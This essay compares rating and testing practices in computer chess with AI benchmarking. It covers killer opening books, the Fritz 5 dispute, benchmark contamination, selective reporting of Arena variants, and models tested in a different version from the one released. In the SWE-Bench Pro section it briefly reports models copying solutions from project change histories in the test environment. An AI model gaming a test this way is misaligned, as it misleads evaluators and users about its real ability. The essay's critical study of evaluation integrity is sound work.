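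Berger also used killer books to explain why a program's rating tended to fall as it aged. Its prepared lines no longer worked against newer opponents, whose programmers had prepared lines against it. This could have added to the decline that follows when a program enters the rating list with a few lucky results.

### Storing the wins

Preparing a killer book by hand took a lot of work. Autoplayers, which let two programs play long series of games without anyone entering moves, made it much easier. SSDF had used one since November 1994, thanks to Christian Donninger in Vienna, and programmers could run the same kind of series before releasing a product.

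In a March 1998 forum exchange, Dirk Frickenschmidt described how a programmer could tune a program to a known opponent. The programmer has the unreleased program play many games against a rival already rated on the Swedish list, discards the losses and perhaps the draws, and copies the wins into the opening book up to a chosen move. Book learning makes a program prefer openings that have brought it good results, so when a tester pairs the two programs, the new one heads for a stored win. The rival repeats its earlier moves, and the game ends the same way.

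Suppose the two programs are equally strong, and the new one can replay a stored win in a share r of their games. It wins all of those games and scores 50% in the others, so its total score is

r + (1 − r) × 0.5

With r = 0.3, this gives 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65. The Elo formula converts 65% to a lead of 400 × log10(0.65 / 0.35), or about 108 points, although the true difference is zero.

Frickenschmidt conceded that every repeated win had once been a real win, but he called the method a "heavy cheat" because it leaves out most of the losses the program would otherwise have suffered. Keith Ian Price proposed a common autoplayer standard as a remedy. A program that lost a game identical to an earlier defeat could protest, and the autoplayer would award it the game. If the winner had added a few irrelevant moves to disguise the repetition, SSDF would decide.

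Hyatt thought this was silly and preferred to "let learning take its course". A program that doesn't learn keeps losing the same game, and its author must fix it or accept a lower place on the list. SSDF had taken much the same view in 1995, when it wrote that a program stupid enough to lose the same game several times was itself to blame.

Hyatt was right that a program with this weakness is a worse product. But learning can't prevent the first loss in each line, and in a 20-game match, six different stored wins are enough to reach the 30% in the example. Learning also worked badly on a list run by volunteers. Berger pointed out that nobody guaranteed a program would play all its games on the same machine. A copy in one tester's home could learn to avoid a losing line while the copies in nine other homes kept playing it. Owners of an old program without book learning also had no way to add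 it.

### Old opponents, neutral books and imposed openings

SSDF disliked killer books but did not disqualify games played with them, because it expected somebody to protest if it did. Instead, it tested each program against as many opponents as possible, including old programs "hiding in the closets" of its members. A programmer could prepare for the main competitors on the market but was unlikely to own all the other programs.

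This reduces the advantage but doesn't remove it. If the program in the example plays a fifth of its games against the rival it has prepared for and the rest against other equally strong programs, it scores 0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 50% = 53%. Its rating is then about 21 points too high instead of 108, which is close to the differences that SSDF told readers to ignore. The size of the reduction depends on the mix of opponents, and SSDF was limited to those its testers owned. Berger complained that Fritz 4 had played almost only dedicated chess computers, and that the number of games between any two opponents varied widely.

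CCRL doesn't let programs use their own books. Its testers use general books, which nobody has tuned to a particular engine, and both engines in a match use the same one. The book can cover at most 12 moves per side. CCRL also excludes engines that can't switch off their own books, and it turns off all learning. Kirill Kryukov explained that a large team would never agree on a single book, so testers choose their own within these limits. These rules stop both killer books and stored wins, but they also mean testing programs in a form that their makers didn't intend.

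TCEC imposes the opening moves. The two engines play each opening twice in a row, once from each side, so an opening that favours White helps both equally. For the final, Jeroen Noomen, who used to advise on opening books for the programs Rebel and Rybka, chooses new openings for 50 pairs of games every season, so authors can't prepare for them in advance. The lower leagues draw at random from collections of 557 to 1,000 positions that stay the same from season to season. This gives less protection, because an author could collect many of the positions from published games.

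Many of the openings are deliberately unbalanced. From the normal starting position, TCEC expects nearly 90% draws between the best engines at long time limits. If 95 games of a 100-game final were drawn, the champion might win by three games to two, which could easily be luck. Noomen therefore picks positions in which one side is clearly better, sometimes by the equivalent of more than a pawn, so that the other side has to fight for a draw. If both games in a pair are drawn, or each engine wins with the better side, the pair is tied. An opening is most useful when one engine can hold a difficult position that the other loses.

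TCEC's stated target for the final was 65–80% draws. Only 36 of the 100 games in the 2026 final were draws, presumably because the openings have become more one-sided since TCEC set that target. The organisers admit that few engines would choose most of these positions. They argue that a champion should play well in many kinds of position, and that games become monotonous when engines choose their own openings. In one 100-game test between leading engines, 88% of the games fell into just five of the standard opening categories.

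The world championship adopted set openings in 2023, but only for playoffs. According to *The future of computer chess tournaments*, replacing opening books for the whole event would have been hard for all the participants to accept, because the books had traditionally been one of the main differences between entrants. The organisers also switched the books off in the playoffs, to stop a team from preparing a position and repeating a win from the previous round.

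The software championship needed no playoff that year, so the new rule was tried in the speed championship, where all four entrants tied after 12 rounds. They played 12 more games from set openings, and four of these had a winner. In the earlier rounds, most of the decisive results had come from operators' mistakes or technical faults. Twelve games are too few to establish a draw rate, but the result is consistent with TCEC's experience.

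### Is the book part of the product?

The main objection to neutral books is that buyers get the book along with the engine. Corbit argued in *In case you missed it*, a forum thread about SSDF's testing, that SSDF's list measured exactly what a customer would see at home with the program straight out of the box. Someone who plays online with the book switched on should therefore look at SSDF's rating. Corbit analysed positions with the book off, so CCRL's ratings were more useful to him.

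In another thread, *Question to all testers*, Walker asked why anybody would test programs under conditions they were not designed for. Graham Banks replied that CCRL wanted to measure the engines without the influence of their books or learning. A third contributor added that ordinary players want an engine to help with the openings they like, so they care little which openings suit the engine best.

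Tournament organisers had less reason to isolate the engine from its opening book. Peter Skinner, who ran the online CCT tournaments, called books "an integral part of an engine" and compared limiting them to limiting hardware. But he did ban publicly available books. In *CCT*, a 2010 thread on the new rules, Pedro argued that this was unfair to weaker programs, because their authors couldn't attract a good book maker and would have to make poor books themselves. Miguel, the author of one such program, disagreed. He found it boring to meet the same book repeatedly and wanted to face Noomen's book only once in a tournament.

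An opening book can't be defended as part of the product if customers get a different one. Gary Belton imagined a company that wins the world championship with a killer book, prints the title on the box and sells the program without that book. Harvey Williamson, of the Hiarcs team, replied that buyers don't get an 80-core cluster either, and that a company can at least include a book. When Belton asked whether his team would sell its actual championship book, Williamson said it probably could, but that the book was out of date and so small that a buyer might feel cheated. His answer supports Belton's point, because a book prepared for a few opponents at one event is of little use to anyone else, and a result that depends on it is weak evidence of how good the product is.

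### Contamination and selection

AI developers can fit a model to a benchmark in two ways. The first is contamination, which means that the test questions or their answers are in the model's training data. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of web text, and people copy and discuss benchmark questions online. A contaminated model may recall an answer instead of working it out, much as a chess program replays a stored win.

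Developers can tune a system to a known test without leaked answers by selecting whatever scores best. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a developer who tests a coding agent on a public benchmark, keeps each change that raises the score and discards each change that lowers it. Some of the changes kept are real improvements, but others help only with the peculiarities of those tasks or scored higher by luck. A company can also build several versions of a model, test them all and publish only the highest score, which resembles discarding the losses from a series of chess games.

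### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from repairs that programmers made to open-source projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the old code, and hidden tests check its repair. OpenAI created the set in August 2024, after software engineers screened 1,699 candidates. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set and urged other developers to do the same.

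OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. First, many of the tests were faulty. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name missing from the task description, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

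The second reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about every task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. Gemini did so for one task given only the task's identification number.

These two problems made each other worse. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, were faulty, so a model that had never seen the repairs would have found it hard to score much above 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%. But a model that remembered the original repair could supply the exact name a faulty test required. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that was missing from the task description but had been announced in the project's release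 notes.

This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the material. GPT-5 had access to the right answers while it was generating the questions, but OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed too much in the strongest cases. The size of the effect on scores is much less certain. If GPT-5.2 had solved all 31 tasks from memory, they would account for about 6 percentage points of its score. OpenAI gave no estimate for its competitors' models.

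OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but problems appeared within months. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were so weak that incomplete repairs could pass, while others again demanded details that the task description left out. On that estimate, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks.

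Outsiders had also noticed problems. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The auditor reported this to the maintainers and got no reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied the solutions from the projects' change histories. The test environment contained these histories, so the models could copy the answers without having seen them in training.

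### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

A test author can prevent much of this by keeping the questions private, but then it matters who can see them. In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch AI disclosed this only around the time OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. After complaints in January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* described the arrangement. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch AI would withhold. Other developers needed OpenAI's written permission to see any of the problems or solutions.

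Epoch AI admitted that it had communicated badly. Its contract barred it from naming OpenAI publicly without permission, but it could have told the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was the sponsor, which many of them didn't know. In the LessWrong thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had made a "verbal agreement" not to train on the problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on the withheld set.

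These accounts contain no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a company can use the problems to choose between versions of a model without ever training on them, and an agreement about training doesn't cover that. The arrangement resembles a chess final in which one team has paid for the openings and received most of them in advance.

Epoch AI later used the withheld problems as a check in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, which compares the model's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its results on the rest.

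| Part of FrontierMath | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch AI withheld them |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (290 problems) | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4, the hardest (48 problems) | 25% | 55% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, which is reassuring, but the check is weak. In the lower tiers, OpenAI had 237 solutions and Epoch AI withheld 53, so the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no advantage to one of 25 points. In Tier 4, OpenAI's model did better on the problems that OpenAI had not seen. So did an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 18% of the visible problems and 50% of the others, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The withheld problems in that tier may be easier. Comparing a competitor's model on the same two groups would help test this, because the visible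 problems should be no more familiar to a competitor than the withheld ones.

Keeping questions private also makes mistakes harder to find. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12 others, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Together these made up 42% of the benchmark. Outsiders could audit every public task in SWE-Bench Pro, but they had little chance of noticing the errors in FrontierMath because only twelve of its problems are public.

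### Twenty-seven private variants

Chatbot Arena has no fixed questions. Visitors type whatever they like, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method closely related to Elo's turns the votes into ratings. Because the questions aren't fixed, there is no answer key to leak, but selection is still possible.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these comparisons, or battles, involving 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also sampled battles from the site to identify models that companies were testing under false names. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March. A company could test many variants this way and publish the rating of only one.

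The gain from doing so has a part that is pure luck, which can be calculated. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good variants, so that their measured ratings differ only by random error. The probability that all 27 errors stay below z standard errors is

Φ(z)^27

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. Setting this probability to one half gives Φ(z) = 0.975 and z = 1.95. The best-looking variant is therefore at least 1.95 standard errors above its true rating half of the time, and about 2.0 above it on average. A reader who checks only the published variant's error margin will find a rating near the edge of its 95% range, with no sign that anything is wrong.

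Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, or a standard error of about 11. At that precision, the best of 27 equal variants would be rated about 22 points too high. Two versions that really differed were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In the researchers' simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best rating by about 50 points.

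LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the ratings of the identical copies were within each other's error margins, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is true, but a company that can publish the higher of two ratings benefits from noise. LMArena estimated the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said that it disappears as visitors vote on the published model. The estimate is plausible. With 3,000 votes the standard error is roughly 6 points, so luck would add about 13 points to the best of 27 ratings.

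A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points among their measured ratings, far more than luck produces with that many votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from LMArena, makes the related criticism that the researchers' simulation mixes random error with real differences between variants. It also argues that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job.

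LMArena was right that luck alone probably doesn't produce 50 points. But the variant with the highest rating is the one Arena's voters like best, which isn't necessarily the best at other work. New votes correct a lucky rating, but they still measure what voters like. A competitor that enters only one variant also can't pick its best from several, even if its models are just as good on average. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that LMArena's first reply on social media didn't address the incentive to submit dozens of models and hide the scores of all but one.

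The two sides also disagree on whether every company had the same opportunity to test models privately. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some providers had known about private testing. LMArena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. Most of the paper's first-listed authors worked at Cohere, a company with models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this interest, and LMArena replied that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, including those that handle images.

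Frequent testing also gives a company data. The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the test data from the site and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models had received 29.7% between them. The researchers also trained a model on different mixtures of data. Its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. LMArena objected that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions marked by a language model, so the result doesn't show an equal gain with human voters. Even with that limit, the experiment shows that a company can train a model towards the kind of question that Arena's visitors ask.

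LMArena did promise that if a company has tested more than ten variants at once, the site will mark the published model's rating as "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes. This reduces the boost from luck but may not remove it. If the site combines 3,000 votes from the selection stage with 2,000 new ones, about 60% of the boost remains. Counting only the new votes would remove it. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every variant's score permanently, which would also show how many variants the company had tried.

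### What hidden and renewed tests have achieved

The most direct way to measure the effect of a known test is to run the model on similar questions that it can't have seen. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* defines the gap as

gap = score on the public set − score on the matched private set

In a 2024 experiment, researchers wrote a private counterpart to a public question-answering benchmark and required it to pass four statistical checks of similarity to the original. Of the 20 models tested, some scored as much as 16 percentage points higher on the public version than on the private one. Matching the two versions is difficult, and a lower private score may also mean that the new questions are harder.

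More recent results vary. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, compared 47 model configurations on its public and private halves. The two sets of ability estimates correlated at about 0.97, and no model stood out as much better on the public half. Hidden questions can thus confirm a public ranking as well as undermine one. This agreement may not last, since people will copy and discuss the public half over time.

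*MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well models use outside software, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. Most models did better on the public ones. The difference (public minus private) ranged from −0.8 points for Kimi K2.5 to +9.6 for one of OpenAI's models, and averaged +8.4 for OpenAI's models and +4.8 for Anthropic's. If the public tasks were merely easier, all models should gain roughly the same amount. The researchers treat the differences between companies as a reason to investigate, but not as proof of contamination, partly because they tested only a few models from some companies.

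Without a private test set, outsiders have a much harder time detecting contamination. They can't inspect the training data of most closed models, and many detection methods need access to a model's internal probabilities. *CleanScore* (2026) needs only the model's scores. It compares results on the original questions with results on reworded versions. The researchers calibrated the method on four models they had deliberately contaminated. A drop on the reworded questions suggests that the model had memorised the wording. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence that the model is uncontaminated, because a model that has learned the answer itself may still give it to a reworded question.

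Private questions don't stay fully private either, because an evaluator has to send them to the developer's servers to test a closed model. Singh and colleagues noted that companies which host their own models receive every prompt that Arena's visitors send to those models. A private benchmark is exposed in the same way from its first test, although the developer doesn't receive the answers. Evaluators therefore have a good reason to replace the questions regularly, as TCEC does with the openings for its final.

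Epoch AI has also built a test with no known answers. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. A model has a fixed budget to prove or disprove each statement, and the statements are written in Lean so that a computer can check the proof. No developer can have trained a model on a solution that nobody has found, but a model may still draw on earlier work. Epoch AI reported that when GPT-5.4 Pro solved a new problem in FrontierMath, it appeared to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Once somebody publishes a proof of one of the 68 problems, later models can learn it, so that problem no longer tests whether they could have found the proof themselves.

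## Was the version tested the version people could use?

Buyers who consult a rating list expect the testers to have used the program sold in shops. In early 1998, a competitor claimed that SSDF had abandoned this principle for its top-rated program. The same question comes up with AI models, because a company can submit one version for testing and release another, or change a model after release without changing its name.

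### The Fritz 5 dispute

SSDF depended on manufacturers for copies of the programs it tested. In 1995, it explained that it needed about ten original disks of each program to supply 15 to 20 testers, and couldn't afford to buy them. Most programmers sent disks promptly because they cared about their place on the list. ChessBase, which sold Fritz, was slower, so SSDF started testing Fritz 3 late. It eventually received two disks.

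Fritz 4 then ranked only 28th, more than 80 points below Fritz 3, according to Berger, who thought the testers' computers might be partly to blame. By default the program used only half a megabyte for its hash table, and users with less than 16 MB of memory couldn't increase this under Windows 95. On a computer with 8 MB, the program might have to use the hard disk as memory, which could slow it almost to a standstill. So ChessBase had a legitimate reason to care about the memory in SSDF's computers when Fritz 5 came out.

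This time ChessBase supplied a special configuration, and Fritz 5 led the list of 22 February 1998. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF*, an open letter to SSDF followed on 10 March from Ossi Weiner, whose Munich company sold rival products. A week later, Weiner (1998), in *The Fritz 5 scandal*, set out his accusations at length:

- ChessBase had given SSDF a private autoplayer, while anyone could buy the autoplayers for the other programs.
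- The program file was different from the one on sale. It refused to run without a special opening book or with less than 64 MB of memory.
- The opening book was the Powerbook, an add-on that did not normally come with Fritz 5.
- Fritz 5 had 64 MB of memory, and 128 MB in some games, while its competitors ran on standard 32 MB machines.

Weiner called the result a "Formula 1 Fritz" racing against street cars. The private autoplayer and program file were a more serious problem than the extra memory or the Powerbook, because nobody outside SSDF could repeat the test without them. A customer could add memory to a computer, and the Powerbook was at least an add-on to a product on sale.

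The extra memory probably made little difference. The programmer Kathe Spracklen had once estimated that doubling the hash table gained about 7 rating points, and SSDF had found nothing to contradict this. At that rate, increasing it from 32 to 64 MB would have gained about 7 points, and to 128 MB about 14.

The effect of the book is harder to estimate. Weiner quoted a message in which Matthias Wüllenweber of ChessBase described preparing for the 1997 championship in Paris. Fritz had played about 400 games against ChessGenius 5, scoring around 80% with Black in one opening, the Caro-Kann, and perhaps 30% in another, the French. ChessBase chose the openings that had gone well. Weiner believed ChessBase had also prepared for Rebel, but neither program played in Paris, and Fritz finished 16th. The message shows that ChessBase used automatic games to choose openings against a program on SSDF's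 list, but not how many of those openings were in the Powerbook.

### A competitor's figures

Weiner's most striking claim was a gap of 80 to 100 rating points between Fritz 5's automatic games and its games played by hand. The hand-played sample was 134 games by Eric Hallsworth and readers of the magazine *Selective Search*, in which Fritz ranked fourth. If about a third of those games were draws, the margin of error was nearly 50 points either way. The Swedish rating also had a margin of error, but chance alone is fairly unlikely to explain a gap that large.

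The comparison has other weaknesses. Weiner was a competitor and had separated these games from a larger set in which Fritz came first. The two groups of games may also have involved different opponents. Even a real gap wouldn't prove tampering, because a long automatic series gives a program with book learning more chances to repeat stored wins.

Weiner also cited about 50 games run by Enrique Irazoqui, in which Fritz scored slightly under 50% against strong rivals. Irazoqui had given Fritz the Powerbook and 64 to 100 MB of memory. If the book and memory had caused the high Swedish rating, Fritz should have done well in these games too. Fifty games are too few to be conclusive, since the margin of error is about 80 rating points, but they don't support Weiner's complaints about the book and the memory.

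His most serious allegation was that the autoplayer could reach the opponent's computer and override some of its files, so that, for example, the opponent could no longer save games. He then asked whether anyone could rule out interference with the opponent's learning or clock. Nobody outside ChessBase could rule it out, but that isn't evidence that it happened.

### ChessBase's defence and what followed

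ChessBase's supporters cited a precedent from 1995, when SSDF tested a DOS version of ChessGenius 4 although only the Windows version was on sale. Weiner answered that there was no autoplayer for Windows programs at the time, so SSDF had asked the programmer, Richard Lang, for help. Lang sent a version with the same engine and opening book, and asked for no extra memory. Weiner's company had measured a speed difference of less than 2% between the two versions.

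These differences made Lang's version much easier to defend. But the case contradicts Weiner's claim that SSDF had now accepted a version unavailable to the public "for the first time", because by his own account the DOS version of ChessGenius 4 went on sale only in 1997.

Weiner then explained what happened when Lang did sell a DOS version, with ChessGenius 5. Competitors could now play automatic games against it and tune their programs to beat it. It had no book learning, and it lost many points on the Swedish list. Weiner told this story to show that Lang had gained nothing, but it also explains why ChessBase kept its autoplayer private. The secrecy protected Fritz, while ChessBase could still run long series against everybody else. Weiner reported that some programmers were now planning to publish no autoplayer, or to make special versions for SSDF.

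Part of the public argument concerned Weiner's separate suspicion that the British grandmaster John Nunn had secretly designed a test to suit Fritz 5. Frederic Friedel and Dieter Steinwender, of ChessBase and the magazine *Computer-Schach & Spiele*, replied in a letter of April 1998. schaakcomputers.nl, which collects old German magazine articles, reproduces the letter. The magazine also published an article about Weiner's attacks. The magazine was no more neutral than Weiner, since people who earned money from Fritz controlled at least part of it, as Hal Bogner had pointed out in Berger's 1996 thread.

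Weiner wanted SSDF to refuse any program whose autoplayer wasn't on sale. He didn't blame SSDF's volunteers, who he thought had only wanted to be friendly to ChessBase. Fritz remained among the leaders. *fritz back on the top* (Karlsson, 2002) credits Fritz's programmer, Frans Morsch, with first place in 15 of the 22 lists since 1998. SSDF's later tables did give readers more information. In ChessBase's *Fritz still on top of the computer world*, the entries for PC programs list the amount of memory as well as the processor, while SSDF's 1995 example of a typical entry didn't include memory.

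Weiner also offered 3,000 German marks to the first person to write a universal autoplayer for all the leading programs. A day earlier, in the thread with Hyatt, Keith Ian Price had defended his own idea for a common standard on the grounds that "proprietary code leaves room for accusations whether founded in truth or not". Hyatt replied that it would take him a day on Unix but be a headache on the various versions of DOS and Windows. Programmers eventually settled on common protocols for connecting an engine to an interface, so a tester can run any engine in the same neutral software and its maker has no reason to supply an autoplayer.

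### When a new version arrives during testing

SSDF also had to deal with updates that developers disclosed. It had played 150 of its 229 games with Hiarcs 2.0 when the program's author, Mark Uniacke, sent version 2.1. SSDF finished the test with the old version. Uniacke expected the new one to gain only 10 to 15 rating points, and detecting so small a difference would have taken about 4,000 games with each version. Starting again would have used up the testers' time for almost no information. SSDF also labelled the rating as Hiarcs 2.0, so readers knew which version it applied to.

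A fix to Rebel 7 caused more confusion because the corrected program was still called 7.0. Berger noted that readers of the Swedish list couldn't tell which version SSDF had rated. He had similar doubts about Fritz 4, which he tested on positions from a 1995 championship where Quest, a closely related program, had lost games through questionable moves. In almost all the cases where version 4.0 repeated Quest's move, 4.01 found a better one, but Berger wasn't sure whether the engine was better or had merely learned from those games.

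SSDF admitted in a comment published by ChessBase that it usually switched to the corrected version but often mixed the two versions' results. If a fix is worth 40 points and each version plays half the games, the combined rating will be about 20 points too low for the version now on sale and 20 too high for the old one. Playing more games in the same proportion won't remove the error. A precise build number, such as the 7.0.0.6 that Karlsson gave for Fritz in 2002, helps if testers keep each version's results separate.

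CCRL tests stable versions and generally only public ones, but its members can decide to include a private or beta version. If the author later releases the beta and says that its strength hasn't changed, CCRL renames the old games so that they count for the release. Testers then don't have to play hundreds of games again, but they rely on the word of somebody who benefits from a good rating. If the engine is open source, they can check the claim. Stockfish's developers run each new version on a fixed set of positions to a fixed depth and record how many positions it searches. If two versions give the same count, they almost certainly choose the same moves, except where a difference in speed affects the choice.

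TCEC has to stop authors from improving their engines during a competition without making spectators watch an engine that keeps crashing. Under the 2018 rules, given in Chessdom's *TCEC Season 13*, an engine promoted to a higher division could have an update to fix bugs found in the previous division, but the update counted as one "strike". Otherwise the engine continued with the version first submitted, though its author could change the settings. Three crashes also meant three strikes, and the organisers then annulled all the engine's games. An updated engine presumably started the next division with one strike already against it.

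TCEC allowed one repair per division for serious faults, such as crashes, that testing before the season had missed. Losing on time didn't qualify. If the repair failed, the organisers could reduce the engine's processor cores or hash table, or switch off its endgame tablebases, for the rest of the division.

The strike was sensible because organisers can't easily tell a bug fix from a general improvement when an author keeps the code private. The penalty gave authors a reason to update only when a bug was worse than the strike. The temptation to update was strong. According to the same announcement, Deus X's author, a newcomer in the lowest division, was already building a stronger version that he believed could compete in the highest.

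### Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download on 5 April 2025. Meta advertised a Chatbot Arena rating of 1417, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But that rating was for Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, a different version from the one people could download.

Meta had disclosed this, though not prominently. The announcement attributed the rating to an "experimental chat version", and a note on a chart described that version as optimised for conversation. Users who compared that version with the released one noticed that the experimental version gave longer, chattier answers with many emojis.

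Within days, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters, and that Meta's reading of the rules wasn't what LMArena expected from developers. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge the answers for themselves, and promised to change its policy to make evaluations fair and reproducible. It also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd, below several models that were many months old.

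Meta said that it experimented with all kinds of custom variants, and that this one was a chat-optimised version that also did well on the site. It denied training its models on test sets. The denial may well be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint. Meta had tested many private variants before the release, and it advertised the rating of one that it didn't give to developers.

The fall of 30 places somewhat exaggerates the difference, because models in the middle of the table have similar ratings, so a small change can move one past many others. Still, a developer choosing a model to download would have been badly misled. ChessBase's customers could have added a Powerbook and more memory to the program they had bought, but Meta's customers couldn't download the experimental weights. LMArena was right to list the public version separately, but Meta had already had the publicity of a launch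 in second place.

### The o3 that ARC Prize tested and the o3 that OpenAI sold

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. ARC Prize tested a preview on its ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. When OpenAI released a model under the same name in April 2025, ARC Prize tested that too.

| Model | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, December 2024 | 6 attempts per task | 75.7% |
| o3 preview, December 2024 | 1,024 attempts per task | 87.5% |
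| Released o3, April 2025 | low effort | 41% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | medium effort | 53% |

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview ARC Prize had tested in December. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and use in products, and every compute setting it sold was smaller than the one used in the December test. It had also trained the preview on three quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles, but had not trained the released model on any of them.

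None of this makes the December result false. ARC Prize had published the number of attempts, and developers are allowed to train on the public training puzzles. But people remembered 87.5% as the score of "o3", and customers could never buy a system that achieved it. The table also can't show how much of the drop came from the model itself, because the training data and the inference budget changed too.

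In December OpenAI reported that o3 scored just over 25% on FrontierMath. Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness or more inference compute, and noted that the two tests covered different sets of problems. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released model for speed and practical use.

ARC Prize now calls the earlier system "o3-preview". The new name provides most of the disclosure needed, because readers can see that the two sets of scores belong to different products. It would have been more useful in December, when newspapers were reporting the result.

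### Changes to a model already in use

A chess program on a disk stays the same until its owner installs an update. Most users of a leading AI model send their questions to the developer's servers, so the developer can change what they receive without any action on their part. There are several ways for this to happen:

- The company can replace the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, while keeping the same name.
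- A router can send some questions to a smaller or differently configured model.
- The system prompt, a set of instructions that the company adds before the user's question, can change.
- The company can store the weights with fewer digits, a form of compression called quantisation, which makes a model cheaper to run but can make it less accurate.

Anthropic documented a case of this kind on 17 September 2025, after weeks of complaints that its Claude models had got worse. It had found three overlapping bugs. One of them, starting on 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but after the company changed how it distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one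 message misrouted.

The other two bugs affected how the models selected tokens. A faulty server setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A software change exposed a compiler error that could make the system drop the most likely next token.

Many users had suspected that Anthropic was saving money by weakening its models at busy times. The company denied this and said it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. It acknowledged that its evaluations had missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules had also limited engineers' access to the conversations users were complaining about, it said. It promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the servers that customers use.

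The explanation was unusually detailed, and the different symptoms fit three separate bugs better than a single decision to cut costs. But outsiders could not check the diagnosis, because only Anthropic could see the routing records.

### How outsiders can detect a change

The simplest method is to ask the same questions at regular intervals and compare the scores. But a fault that affects few requests barely changes the average. Suppose a model normally solves 80% of a set of tasks, and a faulty server cuts this to 40%. If 16% of requests go to that server, the overall score falls by 0.16 × 40, or 6.4 percentage points. A tester would need about 330 attempts both before and after the change for the margin of error to be as small as the drop. If only 0.8% of requests go there, the score falls by 0.32 points and the tester needs about 120,000 attempts each time.

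Misrouting also affected some of Anthropic's users more than others, because once a faulty server had handled a user's request, that user's later requests were likely to go to the same server. One tester might therefore have seen no problems while another saw many. Testing from several accounts would help, as would a public record of users' complaints.

A model's answers can change without its ability declining. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) initially reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4% between its March and June versions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in that test was prime. The March version nearly always called the numbers prime and the June version nearly always said they weren't. The test therefore found a real change in behaviour,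 but it couldn't show whether either version could tell primes from other numbers.

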